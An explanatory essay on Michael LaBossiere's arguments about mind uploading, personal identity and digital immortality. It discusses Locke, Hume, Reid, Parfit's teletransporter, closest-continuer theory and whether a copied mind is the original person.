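# Michael LaBossiere on mind uploading, personal identity and digital immortality

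## The question LaBossiere asks about uploaded minds

Mind uploading means moving or copying a person's mind from a brain into a computer or other machine. Nobody can do it yet. Science fiction has made the idea familiar, usually as a way for characters to outlive their bodies. Philosophers are interested in it because it raises the old question of what a person is and what it takes for that person to continue to exist. Michael LaBossiere, a philosophy professor at Florida A&M University, has written about uploading for general readers on A Philosopher's Blog. He asks whether the mind in the machine would be the original person or somebody else who closely resembles them.

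One of LaBossiere's examples is an imaginary company that sells a kind of life insurance. The company backs a customer up to a storage system, and when the customer's original body dies, it restores the backup to a clone or a robot. (Only the robot makes the customer an uploaded mind in the full sense, because a clone returns the backup to a biological brain.) LaBossiere points out that the customer could be paying to survive, or could be paying for "someone who thinks they are you" to go to the customer's house after the customer's death and make out with the customer's spouse.

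A buyer could not learn from earlier customers whether the procedure preserves a person or creates a replica. Suppose the backup is perfect. The restored person remembers signing the contract and worrying about it, and reports with some relief that the procedure worked. But a brand-new person with the same stored memories would report all of this just as sincerely. The spouse could not tell either, since everything the spouse could check (the voice, the jokes, the knowledge of where the spare key is) would match in both cases. So one would expect a long list of satisfied clients whether the clients survived or died and were replaced by replicas. Before dying, the buyer needs an argument about what makes someone the same person.

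The answer also affects what the policy is worth. Ordinary life insurance benefits other people, and a parent might reasonably pay for a replacement to raise the children, even while believing that the replacement would be someone else. But a customer who only wants to go on living would gain nothing from a replacement who was someone else.

*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, an essay on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's Substack, works through a similar arrangement in more detail. The customers are two AI neighbors, Shriya and Alaleh, imagined as conscious persons with roughly human emotions and thinking. Each pays for an expensive backup once a year, so that if the processors that run her are destroyed, someone can buy a new robotic body and reinstall the saved information. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup five months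 old. From the inside, she would be indistinguishable from Shriya on the day of the backup, so she remembers nothing of the last five months, including the jump. LaBossiere's customer would face the same gap unless the company recorded continuously. Unlike Shriya, that customer also needs someone to get a mind out of a living brain and into storage, which the example assumes is possible.

### Two senses of "the same"

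When people talk about "the same person", they often conflate two relations that philosophers distinguish. Qualitative identity is exact likeness, such as that between two new copies of a novel. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing. If you lend a friend one of those copies and it comes back with a coffee stain and a broken spine, it is numerically identical to the book you lent but no longer qualitatively identical to it. Likewise, a woman of seventy may share few traits with the girl she was at seven, but she is numerically identical to that girl. Exact likeness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for numerical identity over time.

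The insurance company's engineers can work on qualitative identity, since a finer scan or a more faithful body would make the restored person more like the customer. It is much less clear that such improvements affect numerical identity, which is what a customer who wants to survive is paying for. The problem would therefore remain even if the technology worked perfectly.

LaBossiere draws the same distinction when he says that what he calls technological immortality, surviving bodily death by technical means, requires that you continue "and not just someone like you." He qualifies "immortality" with "or as close as possible", which seems right, since robots break and companies go bankrupt. The puzzle would be the same if the upload lasted only one afternoon after the original body died.

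He sets the same requirement in an essay on ghosts. On his working definition, a ghost must have lost its original body to death and must still be the person who died; otherwise it is only a phantasm or a residue. He allows that its mental features may change, and mentions fictional ghosts who become fixated on revenge and lose their more human qualities. So a ghost can be the same person despite being quite unlike them in life. The restored customer, by contrast, might have every trait of the dead person without being that person. LaBossiere's essays on re-animating dead celebrities as holograms or with AI deal only with imitation. He assumes that the re-animations do not think or feel, and he argues about consent, ownership and respect for the dead without discussing identity.

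### The three parts of the problem

LaBossiere divides the problem of personal identity into three questions: what makes something a person, what makes it distinct from all other things, and what makes it the same person over time. Each question poses a problem for the insurance policy.

A robot that holds all of the customer's records might have no mind, in which case the company has built an elaborate talking memorial and there is no point in asking who it is. If the robot does have a mind, it is a person, but that doesn't establish that it is the customer, since any stranger is a person too.

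Distinctness concerns what makes the customer this individual rather than any other, even one who is exactly similar. Persistence across time concerns what connects the customer who signed the contract with whoever wakes up after the customer's death. Explaining distinctness does not necessarily explain persistence. A fingerprint, for example, tells one living person apart from everyone else, but nobody thinks that a man who loses his hands has ceased to exist.

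In his post on uploading, however, LaBossiere expects the basis of identity both to make me who I am, distinct from everyone else, and to be what continues if I survive. The main difficulty he raises for uploading comes from requiring both, because a company that can restore a mind once could presumably restore it twice. One could dispute whether the same thing has to account for both distinctness and persistence.

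He also remarks that in fiction the author decides whether the upload is the same person. A novelist can write that the heroine woke up inside the computer, and in that novel she did, but this doesn't show that a real customer would. Vivid stories can make readers more confident than they should be that the upload is the same person.

### LaBossiere and his writings on the subject

Questions about likeness and distinctness are close to LaBossiere's academic specialty. According to his faculty profile, Florida A&M University's *Michael C. LaBossiere*, he received his doctorate in philosophy from Ohio State University in 1993, began teaching at Florida A&M that year, and has been a professor since 2009. He teaches ethics, epistemology and metaphysics, the study of what exists and what makes a thing what it is. His early journal articles include "Swapped Tropes" (1993), "Substances and Substrata"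 (1994) and "Laws and Universals" (1996). A trope is a property that belongs to only one thing, such as the redness of one apple as opposed to the exactly similar redness of the apple beside it. LaBossiere says on his blog that he accepts tropes, so he approaches uploading already believing that two things can be exactly alike and still be distinct.

He later turned to artificial beings, publishing two book chapters on them in 2017, one about how to test their moral status and one about the ethics of virtual beings. As a graduate student, he earned money writing for the publishers of tabletop role-playing games, including *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Cyberpunk*, and he still writes game material. This work shows in his essays, which often use ghosts, zombies or time travelers as examples.

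His fullest discussion of uploading for general readers is a short post on the blog, which was online by July 28, 2025, according to a reader's comment. He starts from John Locke's view that a person extends as far back as their memory does, then considers what follows if a mind can be copied, or if it can only be transferred. Several other posts bear on the same question. In one, he considers whether the physical principle that information cannot be destroyed offers any hope of an afterlife. In another, a soldier repeatedly goes back through a time gate to meet herself, until there are enough of her to fight off an invasion. The film *Ex Machina* also prompted him to review the main theories of mind and consider which would allow a machine to have a mind.

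LaBossiere (2023) discusses immortality for an academic readership in *On digital souls & "God's" robots*, under the subtitle "immortality through AAI?" The article is about twenty pages long and appears in a special issue of *Divus Thomas* on artificial intelligence and theism.

### Why argue about a technology nobody has

The insurance company appears in an essay in which LaBossiere defends philosophers against the charge that they waste their time on things that do not exist. He distinguishes two forms of the charge. The first is that a philosopher who writes about future technology speculates twice, once about what the future will contain and once in the usual philosophical way, and that speculation about speculation cannot be worth much. (He is unsure whether the two uncertainties add or multiply.) The second grants that philosophy has some value but objects to where philosophers direct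 their effort. For example, they could work on the many unsolved moral problems of current wars instead of the ethics of autonomous weapons that may come later. LaBossiere concedes that this objection has considerable appeal. A student who has not finished this term's coursework should not be working on assignments she might get four semesters from now, and a homeowner with a hole in the roof should not be daydreaming about force fields.

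LaBossiere replies that the complaint rests on a principle nobody could live by. If people may only do the most useful thing open to them, it is wrong to cook a fancy meal when a plain one would leave time to work on poverty. It is also wrong to read a book for pleasure, or to start another social media company that will probably fail. For almost any activity, there is something better the person could be doing, and people who tried to obey the principle would wear themselves out and end up doing less good. He still thinks the complaint is fair when someone really does have something better to do and what she is doing instead is harmful enough to need correcting.

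This reply works against the principle in its strict form, but a critic could fall back on a milder one. Reading a novel in the evening is leisure, while philosophers write about uploading partly as their job, often on a public salary, and it is not absurd to hold paid work to a stricter standard than a hobby. LaBossiere partly answers this by arguing that a philosopher who gave up writing about ethics and cyborgs would be unlikely to solve war, poverty or crime in the hours saved, so the world loses little if they keep writing. But as he says, this defends speculation only as one might defend playing a game or watching a sunset, and he wants a better defense.

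The better defense is that problems are easier to deal with before they arrive. Engineers have to program what a driverless car will hit when it cannot avoid a crash, and it helps if people have already argued about the choice. LaBossiere says the same about automated weapons and the genetic and technological modification of humans. He would rather have some moral guidance in advance than rush to find it afterwards.

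LaBossiere uses the insurance policy to answer a skeptic who might accept all of those ethical cases but still see no use in metaphysics. A sensible customer would first want to know whether the restored backup would be them, which is clearly a metaphysical question.

The worry about double speculation has some force against the ethical cases, because a framework worked out for an imagined weapon may fit the real one badly, but it has less force here. Any method that stores a person's mind and runs it elsewhere will leave its customers with the same question, even if the technology takes a form nobody now expects, so the argument needs very little forecasting. The customer also can't wait and see, because one who was wrong about the backup will already be dead, whereas regulators can rewrite a bad rule for driverless cars after a year on the road.

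## Memory and consciousness as what makes a person the same

LaBossiere opens his post on uploading by comparing human memory to computer memory. Anyone can move a computer's files to another machine, so uploading a mind might seem to mean uploading its memories. If memories also make people who they are, the insurance company has to get everything the customer remembers into the robot.

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher on whom LaBossiere draws, called memory the storehouse of our ideas, but then withdrew most of the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* explains that Locke thought ideas are "actually no where" while nobody is thinking them. On his view, to have a memory is to be able to revive a past perception, along with the sense of having had it before. So the company would have to reproduce that ability, and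 a record of past episodes, such as a diary, would not be enough.

### Person, human being and soul

Locke set out his theory in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He held that what makes a thing the same over time depends on what kind of thing it is. A mass of matter becomes a different mass if it loses a single atom, but an oak remains the same oak while its matter comes and goes, because one life continues in it.

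For Locke, a human being (his word is "man") is an animal of a certain shape, and lasts as long as one life continues in one organized body. A soul is a thinking substance. Boeker, in *Locke on Relations, Identity, Persons, and Personal Identity*, notes that Locke uses the word whether that substance is material or immaterial. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself "the same thinking thing, in different times and places." Locke says it does this only by consciousness, and that personal identity consists only in sameness of consciousness.

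Locke's best-known example is the prince and the cobbler. The soul of a prince, carrying the consciousness of the prince's past life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. Locke thinks everyone can see that the resulting man is the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince did. But he is not the same human being, and everyone else would take him for the cobbler.

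The prince's soul and consciousness move together in this example, so it doesn't show which of them makes him the same person. Locke separates the two elsewhere. A man alive today might have the soul that Nestor had at the siege of Troy, but Locke denies that he is Nestor if he is conscious of nothing Nestor did. Locke also holds that if the same consciousness could pass from one soul to another, the person would remain the same.

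Locke wanted a theory that would make sense of the resurrection, in which the dead rise in bodies somewhat different from their old ones and must still answer for their lives. LaBossiere's customer is in a similar position. A robot is not an animal, so it could not be the same human being as the customer, but on Locke's theory it might still be the same person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some issues in Locke's Philosophy of Mind*, Locke also thought that, for all we know, God could give suitably arranged matter the power to think.

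### Is Locke's consciousness memory?

LaBossiere summarizes Locke as saying that you are your consciousness, which, "crudely put", is your memory. He infers that if Locke is right about this but wrong that God would prevent copying, it is at least metaphysically possible to upload yourself by copying your memories.

This reading has good support. Locke says that a person reaches as far back as their consciousness can extend to past thoughts and actions, and it is hard to see how consciousness could extend to the past except by remembering. Course notes from Pomona College explain the passage this way, as did Locke's eighteenth-century critic Thomas Reid. But Locke introduces consciousness as something that accompanies all thinking, including thinking about the present. A woman tasting soup is conscious of tasting it even if she is remembering nothing.

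The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* describes several alternative interpretations of Locke. Margaret Atherton compares consciousness to the life of an organism, which no other organism can have. Kenneth Winkler thinks a person includes whatever past acts their consciousness presents to them as their own. Weinberg (2011), in *Locke on Personal Identity*, cites Locke's remark that the self has existed in "a continued duration", and takes him to mean that consciousness is itself ongoing, in addition to our momentary awareness of it. She also says that no interpretation has won wide acceptance.

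If consciousness is just memory, a faithful copy of the customer's memories leaves nothing out. On the second reading, consciousness is more like a life, and the robot might have all of the customer's memories without continuing the customer's consciousness, much as an exact replica of an oak would not be the oak. Uploading could still be possible on this reading, since Locke allows gaps in consciousness, such as dreamless sleep, and says that people sometimes recover a memory after twenty years. But LaBossiere's inference would need the further premise that copying the memories also transfers the consciousness.

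### Locke's appeal to God

LaBossiere says that Locke saw the problems that would arise if consciousness "could be transferred or copied". Locke's solution was that God in his goodness would not allow it, which LaBossiere says "seems to be a cheat".

In the passage, Locke asks whether a person could survive a change of soul. He says that depends on whether the consciousness of past actions can pass from one soul to another, and he sees no reason why it couldn't. Remembering is a present representation of a past action, so one soul might represent another soul's action as its own, just as dreams represent things that never happened. Locke relies on God's goodness for assurance that this never occurs, since God would not transfer from one creature to another a consciousness "which draws reward or punishment with it." He offers this answer only until we have clearer views about what thinking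 substances are.

Locke writes about consciousness being transferred, and he worries about someone suffering for another's deeds. He does not ask what would follow if two souls had the same consciousness at once. His closest example comes later, when one consciousness acts in two bodies "by intervals", or by turns. Still, LaBossiere's addition of copying is natural, because a second soul could come to represent a past action as its own without the first soul losing anything. Reid saw this too, and complained that Locke's theory would allow "two or twenty intelligent beings" to be the same person.

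LaBossiere is right that the appeal to God is a poor reason to think that minds will not be transferred. Locke says only that God will not make the transfer, not that God will stop someone else, such as an insurance company, from attempting it. But a defender of uploading doesn't need this part of the passage. Locke goes on to say that if the same consciousness *can* be transferred, the person is preserved, and this claim does not depend on God's goodness.

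Locke's worry about this transfer is odd, because if being conscious of a crime makes someone the criminal, then whoever received the criminal's consciousness would be the criminal and could fairly be punished. Yet Locke describes the transfer as involving a "fatal error", which suggests that a person could seem to remember a deed they had not done. The theologian Isaac Watts argued against Locke that an old consciousness impressed on a later spirit would not be a memory, only "a strong belief of what is false."

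Joseph Butler made the more general objection in 1736 that consciousness of personal identity presupposes personal identity and so cannot constitute it. The robot seems to remember signing the insurance contract, but it really remembers this only if it is the one who signed, so its memories can't settle whether it is the customer. A defender could avoid this circularity by requiring something less than real memory, such as an apparent memory that the original experience caused in some reliable way, which a scan might well provide. The defender would then have to argue that this kind of link is enough for survival, and Watts would certainly say it isn't.

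### Hume and the forgotten days

According to LaBossiere, David Hume offers an "argument by intuition" against Locke. People believe that they existed at times they can't remember. Someone who has forgotten doing something still supposes that they were the one who did it. Memory therefore helps people discover their identity, but something else must make them the same person over time.

Hume makes this argument in *Of Personal Identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He asks who can say what he was thinking and doing on 1 January 1715, 11 March 1719 and 3 August 1733. Nobody who has forgotten those days concludes that someone else lived through them.

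LaBossiere gets the intuition right but oversimplifies the conclusion. Hume writes that memory "does not so much produce as discover" personal identity, in reply to those who think memory produces it *entirely*. Shortly before, he says that memory does help to produce it, because memories resemble the perceptions they recall, and this resemblance leads us to treat a series of perceptions as one continuing thing. He thinks memory shows us a chain of causes and effects among our perceptions, which we then extend to the days we have forgotten, but not a lasting self. He calls the identity we ascribe to the mind "fictitious", and Wolfram (1974), in *Hume on personal identity*, argues that Hume was explaining how we come to make a mistake. Hume is therefore an awkward source for anyone who hopes to find the true basis of identity outside memory.

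Locke had already considered the case of someone who permanently forgets part of their life. He answered that the same human being lived through it but the same person did not, and he cited the law, which doesn't punish a sane man for what he did while mad. This answer is consistent and has some appeal in the case of madness, but it is very hard to believe that someone who has forgotten a dull week in 1719 is not the person who lived through it.

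LaBossiere thinks that Hume then "went off the rails" by making personal identity a matter of grammar. Hume does say that the finer questions about it should be regarded "rather as grammatical than as philosophical difficulties", because the relations that lead us to call something the same can weaken by tiny degrees, with no standard for when the name stops applying. His example of a rebuilt church fits the insurance policy rather well. A brick church falls to ruin and the parish rebuilds it in stone to a modern design. People call it the same church, and Hume thinks they do so more readily because the first was gone before the second existed, so nobody saw the two side by side.

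Hume does not think the dispute is only about words, since people also imagine something unchanging behind the changes, which he considers a real error. Schwerin (2015), in *Language and Hume's Search for a Theory of the Self*, treats Hume's remark about grammar as a profound suggestion about metaphysical problems in general. If Hume is right, a customer who knew everything about the scan and the robot would have no further fact to discover about whether they would survive. LaBossiere gives no argument against this disturbing conclusion. Hume was later less sure of his account, and in an appendix he admits that he can neither correct his opinions about the self nor make them consistent.

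### Reid's officer and the overlapping chain

LaBossiere then moves on from memory, saying there are other options if it fails. He says a simple one, which "cheats a lot", is to talk about uploading the mind, whatever the mind is. The rest of the argument about memory comes from other philosophers, beginning with a case that Reid published in 1785.

A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. He grows up to be an officer and captures an enemy standard, and at that time he remembers the flogging. Late in life he becomes a general, who remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. Suppose that a later person is identical to an earlier one if, and only if, the later one remembers the earlier one's experiences. Then:

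1. The officer remembers the flogging, so the officer is the boy.
2. The general remembers capturing the standard, so the general is the officer.
3. Identity is transitive (if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*), so the general is the boy.
4. The general does not remember the flogging, so the general is not the boy.

The first two steps use the "if" in the definition, and the fourth uses the "only if". Together they lead to a contradiction because identity is transitive and remembering is not. Reid's objection only requires that such a life be possible, and many actual lives are like this.

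Weinberg dates the standard solution to the early 1950s, although H. P. Grice had published a version in 1941. The Grice Club's *Locke and Grice on personal identity* (2020) describes how he built it from "total temporary states", each consisting of all the experiences a person has at a given time. The solution replaces direct memory with a chain of memories. The general remembers being the officer and the officer remembers being the boy, so a chain runs from the general back to the boy. Chains that meet can always be joined into a longer one, so this relation is transitive. Step 4 no longer follows, because the general can be the boy without remembering him.

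Philosophers also added other connections between different times in a person's life, such as an intention formed and later carried out, a belief they keep or a character trait that lasts. On the resulting psychological-continuity view, a person persists through overlapping chains of such connections. John Perry, David Lewis, Sydney Shoemaker and Derek Parfit all presented their versions as descendants of Locke's theory.

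The view also accounts for Hume's example of forgotten days. A man who has no memory of the third of August 1733 presumably remembered it the next day, and his plans and opinions carried on into the following week. Hume's own chain of causes, which we extend "beyond our memory", is a similar idea.

The repair gives up Locke's idea that nobody will have to answer at the last judgment for what they know nothing of, since it makes the general the same person as the boy who robbed the orchard, whether or not he remembers it. Reid would have rejected the repair for a different reason. He thought that memory gives us knowledge of our past, and that what stays the same is a simple, immaterial self that we cannot define in other terms. His example of the officer doesn't prove any of this, because it only counts against the view that identity requires direct memory.

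### One faithful upload

Suppose that the company scans the customer at the last moment of life and restores the scan in a single conscious robot. The robot remembers the customer's last morning, still plans to phone the customer's sister, and has the customer's opinions and bad temper. It is connected to the customer in the same ways that the customer on Tuesday is connected to the customer on Monday. On the psychological-continuity view, the robot is the customer, so the customer has survived, which is what the policy was for. The company would have to copy more than memories, because a robot with the customer's memories but none of the customer's plans or character would have a much weaker connection to the customer.

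Someone could accept the chains of psychological connection and still object to the last link, because the scan runs it through a data file instead of one living brain, as in ordinary life. But a philosopher who insists on the brain no longer explains survival by psychology alone, and has moved some way toward the bodily view, on which a person lasts only as long as a particular living body.

The chain also must not branch. Shriya, the AI neighbor who died parachuting, lived for five months after her last backup, so one chain runs from the backup to the jump and another from the backup to her replacement. A second robot would cause the same problem for LaBossiere's customer, since its chain back to the customer would be just as good as the first robot's.

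## Copying: why a duplicate mind raises doubt about survival

LaBossiere doesn't wait for the company to build a second robot. He thinks that if it could build one, the first robot is already not the customer. From the customer's point of view, his argument runs as follows:

1. If someone can copy my mind once, someone can copy it many times.
2. Whatever makes me who I am must also make me distinct from everyone else.
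3. Something that many beings could have at once cannot make me distinct from everyone else.
4. So if my mind is copyable, it is not what makes me who I am.
5. A copy of my mind has nothing else of mine that could make it me, so the copy is not me.

LaBossiere calls the copy a "technological doppelganger". He sees a paradox here, because surviving as an upload seemed to require a mind that can be copied. If minds cannot be copied, there is no technological immortality, unless a mind can move into a machine without being copied, which he treats as a separate possibility.

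Premise 1 is hard to dispute. The company's backup is a file, and LaBossiere sees no reason why anyone would have to stop at one copy if Locke's God doesn't intervene. Walker (2011) says in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that only computing power would limit the number of copies. Most of the disagreement is about premises 2 and 3, and about whether the customer should mind if the conclusion is true.

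### The transporter

The best-known test case comes from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). A traveler bound for Mars enters a cubicle, where a scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The scanner sends this information by radio to Mars, where a machine uses new matter to build an exact copy of his brain and body. The man who wakes up on Mars even has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think the traveler has reached Mars, while others think he has died and the man on Mars is someone else.

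Parfit then changes the machine. After several years of these trips, the traveler presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that the new scanner records people without destroying them, and that in an hour the traveler can talk to himself on Mars. But the scanner has damaged the traveler's heart, and he will die within a few days. His replica tries to console him over the intercom, promising to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. It seems clear that the replica is someone else, since he feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself.

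According to Pomona College's *The Branch-Line Case* (2023), most people think that the traveler goes to Mars in the original version and stays on Earth in the modified one, even though the beaming and rebuilding are the same in both. LaBossiere's argument implies that he never went to Mars. If a scanner can record him without destroying him, he could always have been copied, so the man who arrived after the first trip was already a doppelganger. On this view, the traveler died on that first trip, years before his heart trouble, and his wife has since been married to a series of replicas.

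Professional philosophers disagree about the simple version. The 2009 PhilPapers survey included the question "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?" The physicist Sean Carroll reported in his blog post *Who Are You?* that 36.1 percent of the 931 respondents accepted or leaned toward survival, 31.1 percent chose death and 32.6 percent gave some other answer. The 2020 survey reversed the options to "death or survival", according to PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, and about 40 percent chose death and 35 percent survival. It also included the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About 54 percent chose death and 27 percent survival. Philosophers who doubt that a computer could be conscious have a reason to choose death for uploading that doesn't apply to the transporter, so the lower figure for survival needn't reflect any worry about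 copies.

### Why two copies cannot both be the original

Call the customer A. When A dies, the company restores the backup to two robots, B in Denver and C in Leeds. Suppose that both robots are numerically identical to A. Then:

1. B = A and A = C.
2. Identity is transitive, so B = C.
3. But B and C are two different robots with two different streams of experience, so B ≠ C.

This is a contradiction, so at most one of them is A. Choosing B over C would be arbitrary, since they have the same memories and came from the same file in the same way. Walker imagines settling the matter by having his own replicas draw numbers from a hat, with the winner declared "The Mark Walker", but nobody would think this was a way to find out which replica, if any, was him.

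The third step is uncertain, because being in different places may not be enough to make B and C two people. In LaBossiere's story "Army of One", a research team on an alien world has found a gate through time and must defend it from invaders with only one trained soldier, Sergeant Vasquez. The historian suggests using the gate to multiply her. The team philosopher objects that only universals (properties that many things can share, such as redness) can be in several places at once. A scientist replies that the gate has already put a can of soda some distance from its earlier self. The philosopher then points out that if the plan were going to work, the army would already be there. Vasquez goes back to a time before the expedition arrived, meets herself repeatedly, and hides. When the invaders come, an army of Vasquezes rushes out and shoots them. The human resources expert, who can't afford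 to pay an army, takes comfort in the thought that Vasquez is still legally one person.

David Lewis's distinction between external and personal time, in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), helps explain how Vasquez could be a whole army. Everyone shares external time, while a traveler's personal time is roughly what her own watch measures. In external time, the whole army fights at once. In Vasquez's personal time, she fights the battle, goes back through the gate, and fights it again from another position. If she breaks her wrist the first time, she has a broken or mended wrist every time after that. But if robot B breaks a wrist, robot C's wrist is unaffected, because B and C are not stages of a single life. They are therefore two people, so the contradiction remains.

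LaBossiere's story has a problem, though, because one Vasquez mentions that "a couple of me got killed". If they are all the same woman, every Vasquez except the oldest must survive the battle to go back and fight it again. Only the oldest can die, so a second death would suggest that some of the soldiers were copies.

### Whether a merely possible copy matters

The contradiction arises only if both robots exist, so if the company restores B and never makes C, B could be A. LaBossiere still concludes that B is not A, because premise 3 is about what many beings *could* have.

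Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, published in 1981, gives a way to reject that premise. On this theory, a later being is the same person as an earlier one if it continues that person closely enough, and more closely than anything else does. Only actual rivals count. A single robot could therefore be the customer, but if there were two equally good robots, neither would be the customer. If the customer lived through the scan, they would be a closer continuer than any robot, having kept their body as well as their mind. A basis of identity can distinguish a person without ruling out every possible rival, just as being the tallest woman in a village distinguishes someone from the other villagers even though a taller woman could move in tomorrow. When Parfit states the psychological-continuity view, he similarly requires that the continuity has not taken a "branching" form.

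The drawback is that B's identity depends on events that don't affect B. B might wake up in Denver as the customer or as a new person, depending on whether a technician in Leeds restores the same file at the same moment.

The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar complaint, which Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, discusses. Suppose that Dave survives a scan, leaving the biological BioDave and a digital DigiDave. The natural thought is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is someone else. Killing BioDave afterwards would surely not turn DigiDave into Dave, and Chalmers thinks that if it did, identity would be "unacceptably extrinsic". (He nevertheless defends uploading, using an argument about replacing the brain gradually.)

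The theory is consistent, even though it seems wrong that a person's survival could depend on what a technician in another city does. LaBossiere gives no argument that what makes someone distinct must exclude possible rivals as well as actual ones. Without one, his premises don't show that a lone upload must be a doppelganger.

### Many instances of one person

LaBossiere himself mentions a reply to premise 2 in *The Metaphysics of Timeline Branching: People* (2025). Sally and Ted travel back in time, Sally kills her grandfather, and a new timeline branches off that contains another Ted. LaBossiere says that whatever makes Ted distinct from everything else suggests there should be only one of him, but adds that someone could argue that it is "philosophically fine to have multiples of the same person". He considers allowing only one per timeline, though he says this restriction would need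 a justification. The restriction wouldn't help the insurance company, because both its robots are in the same timeline.

In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested whether our concept of a person includes the rule that a person can be in only one place at a time. Their participants consistently judged that the same person was in two places at once. However, the participants may have used "the same person" to mean a similar person, and their judgments don't remove the contradiction about A, B and C.

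Walker answers this doubt by distinguishing types from tokens. A type is a pattern that can have many instances, and a token is one of those instances. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. Walker argues that persons are similar. Destructively scanning Mark Walker and making a thousand replicas would destroy the original token and create a thousand new ones, but the Mark Walker type would continue in all of them. He thinks that anyone who simply insists that survival requires the same token is begging the question.

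On this view, B and C are two tokens of one type, so premise 3 is ambiguous. My type could distinguish me from other types of person, just as *Hamlet* is distinct from *Macbeth* however many copies of each there are, but it would not distinguish one token of me from another.

Walker argues that preserving the type can be worth losing the token. He imagines that you are about to have a severe stroke that will destroy many of your memories and end your academic career. Aliens can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. He stipulates that the choice must be selfish, and says that most people he has asked would choose the replica.

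But Walker accepts that the original token dies. LaBossiere's customer wanted more than a likeness, and being two tokens of one type seems very close to just being exactly alike. Ordinary change is also a problem for Walker's view. If my type includes all my present memories and opinions, I will belong to a different type by next year, but if it leaves most of them out, a stranger might belong to the same type as me.

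Goldwater goes further, arguing that a mind is uploadable only if it is an abstract object. He compares uploading to a fax machine, which sends instructions for marking another sheet and leaves the original behind. He thinks uploading can therefore preserve a person only if the person is the information and not the thing that stores it. An uploadable person would have to be like a novel, which survives if any copy does, and not like a painting, which is lost when its canvas burns even if a good reproduction exists. A, B and C could then all be instances of one person without being one particular thing, so there would be no contradiction.

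Goldwater doesn't say whether minds are abstract. He notes that the leading theories of personal identity, including Locke's, treat persons as particular things, and he thinks these theories are therefore incompatible with uploading. LaBossiere could agree with much of this. Both think that a copyable mind can't be a unique particular, but LaBossiere infers that a person is not their mind, whereas Goldwater leaves open that a person is not a unique particular. Goldwater's option is a lot to accept for the sake of insurance, because abstract things such as novels don't feel pain or fear death, and it is hard to see how one could do something like sign a contract.

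### Surviving without being the same person

Parfit would let LaBossiere have his conclusion about identity and deny that it matters. He restates his argument in Parfit (1993), using a case in which one person divides into two:

- Identity is one-one, so one person cannot be identical to two different people.
- What matters in survival need not be one-one. When I divide, my relation to each of the two resulting people contains everything that matters.
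- Therefore identity cannot be what matters in survival.

Parfit thinks that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness. Green, in *Parfit's Teletransporter*, explains that if the machine makes two copies of me, Parfit thinks I survive but am not identical with either copy. Parfit also thinks that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, so the man dying on Earth in the branch-line case is wrong to regard his situation as almost as bad as ordinary death.

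Gustafsson (2017), in *The unimportance of being any future person*, argues that Parfit's argument fails against its intended target, the view that what matters is being identical with *someone* alive at the later time. The argument has a gap, because the premise that I can't be both of the resulting people doesn't rule out my being one of them. Gustafsson develops a version he thinks works.

Anyone who accepts Parfit's reply can buy the policy without settling whether the robot would be them. But the reply also weakens the usual reason for buying it, which is to still exist in the future. *You Survive Teletransportation* (2022) presents an argument that teletransportation doesn't differ in any relevant way from ordinary survival, but acknowledges that this argument may leave us with little self-interested reason to care about surviving at all.

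Immortality makes this worse. Parfit thinks direct connections, such as memories and intentions, matter more than the overlapping chains they form, and he notes that he has few memories of any day twenty years ago. After five hundred years, an upload might have almost no direct connections to the customer who paid for it, even though the chain would be unbroken. Little of what Parfit thinks matters would be left, so the customer would have less reason to care about the upload's five-hundredth year than about its first week.

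### Whether the argument proves too much

LaBossiere applies his argument only to minds, but one could extend it to bodies. Parfit's machine on Mars duplicates a body as exactly as a mind. If nothing that can be duplicated can make me distinct from everyone else, then my body can't, and LaBossiere's premises count against the bodily view as much as against the view that I am my mind. They might even count against souls, if God could make two exactly alike. LaBossiere's essay on timelines mentions Leibniz's monads, simple souls that nothing can split. But a thing that can't be split might still be copied, although Leibniz had other reasons for denying that two things could be exactly alike.

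A defender of the bodily view can answer that the body on Mars is a second body, and its existence doesn't stop the one on Earth from being this particular body. Someone who thinks that people are their minds can give the same answer. The company's robot would have a second mind exactly like the customer's, but the customer's own mind would still be one particular mind, and that could be what made the customer distinct. This answer should appeal to LaBossiere because he believes in tropes.

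If this is right, LaBossiere should give up step 4, because a person could be their mind even though someone could make another mind just like it. The robot might still be a doppelganger, because its mind would be the second one. To show that the robot was the customer, the company would have to show that one particular mind can leave a brain and continue in a machine.

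## Transfer, the body and the functions of a mind

In his post on uploading, LaBossiere allows that a mind might pass from a biological system to a technological one "like handing off a unique item", without anyone making a second instance of it. The customer would then be in the robot. The old body might go on living, but it would be like a house where the customer once lived. He compares the transfer to possession, in which something moves into a new body and takes it over.

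If minds can transfer in this way, LaBossiere's argument about copies doesn't apply, because whatever makes the customer distinct stays unique. But the company would have to transfer the mind rather than copy it and destroy the original, and it is hard to say how the two would differ.

### Moving a file between two disks

When you move a file from one disk to another, the computer copies it to the new disk and then deletes the original. If the power fails just before the deletion, you have two files, and the one on the new disk is exactly as it would have been if the deletion had gone ahead. People don't mind that the original is deleted, because they usually want a file only for its contents.

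Moving the old disk into a new computer is different, because the disk can't arrive in one machine without leaving the other. This suggests that if the same process could have put a mind in the robot while also leaving it in the brain, the company copied the mind, and erasing the brain afterwards doesn't turn the copy into a transfer.

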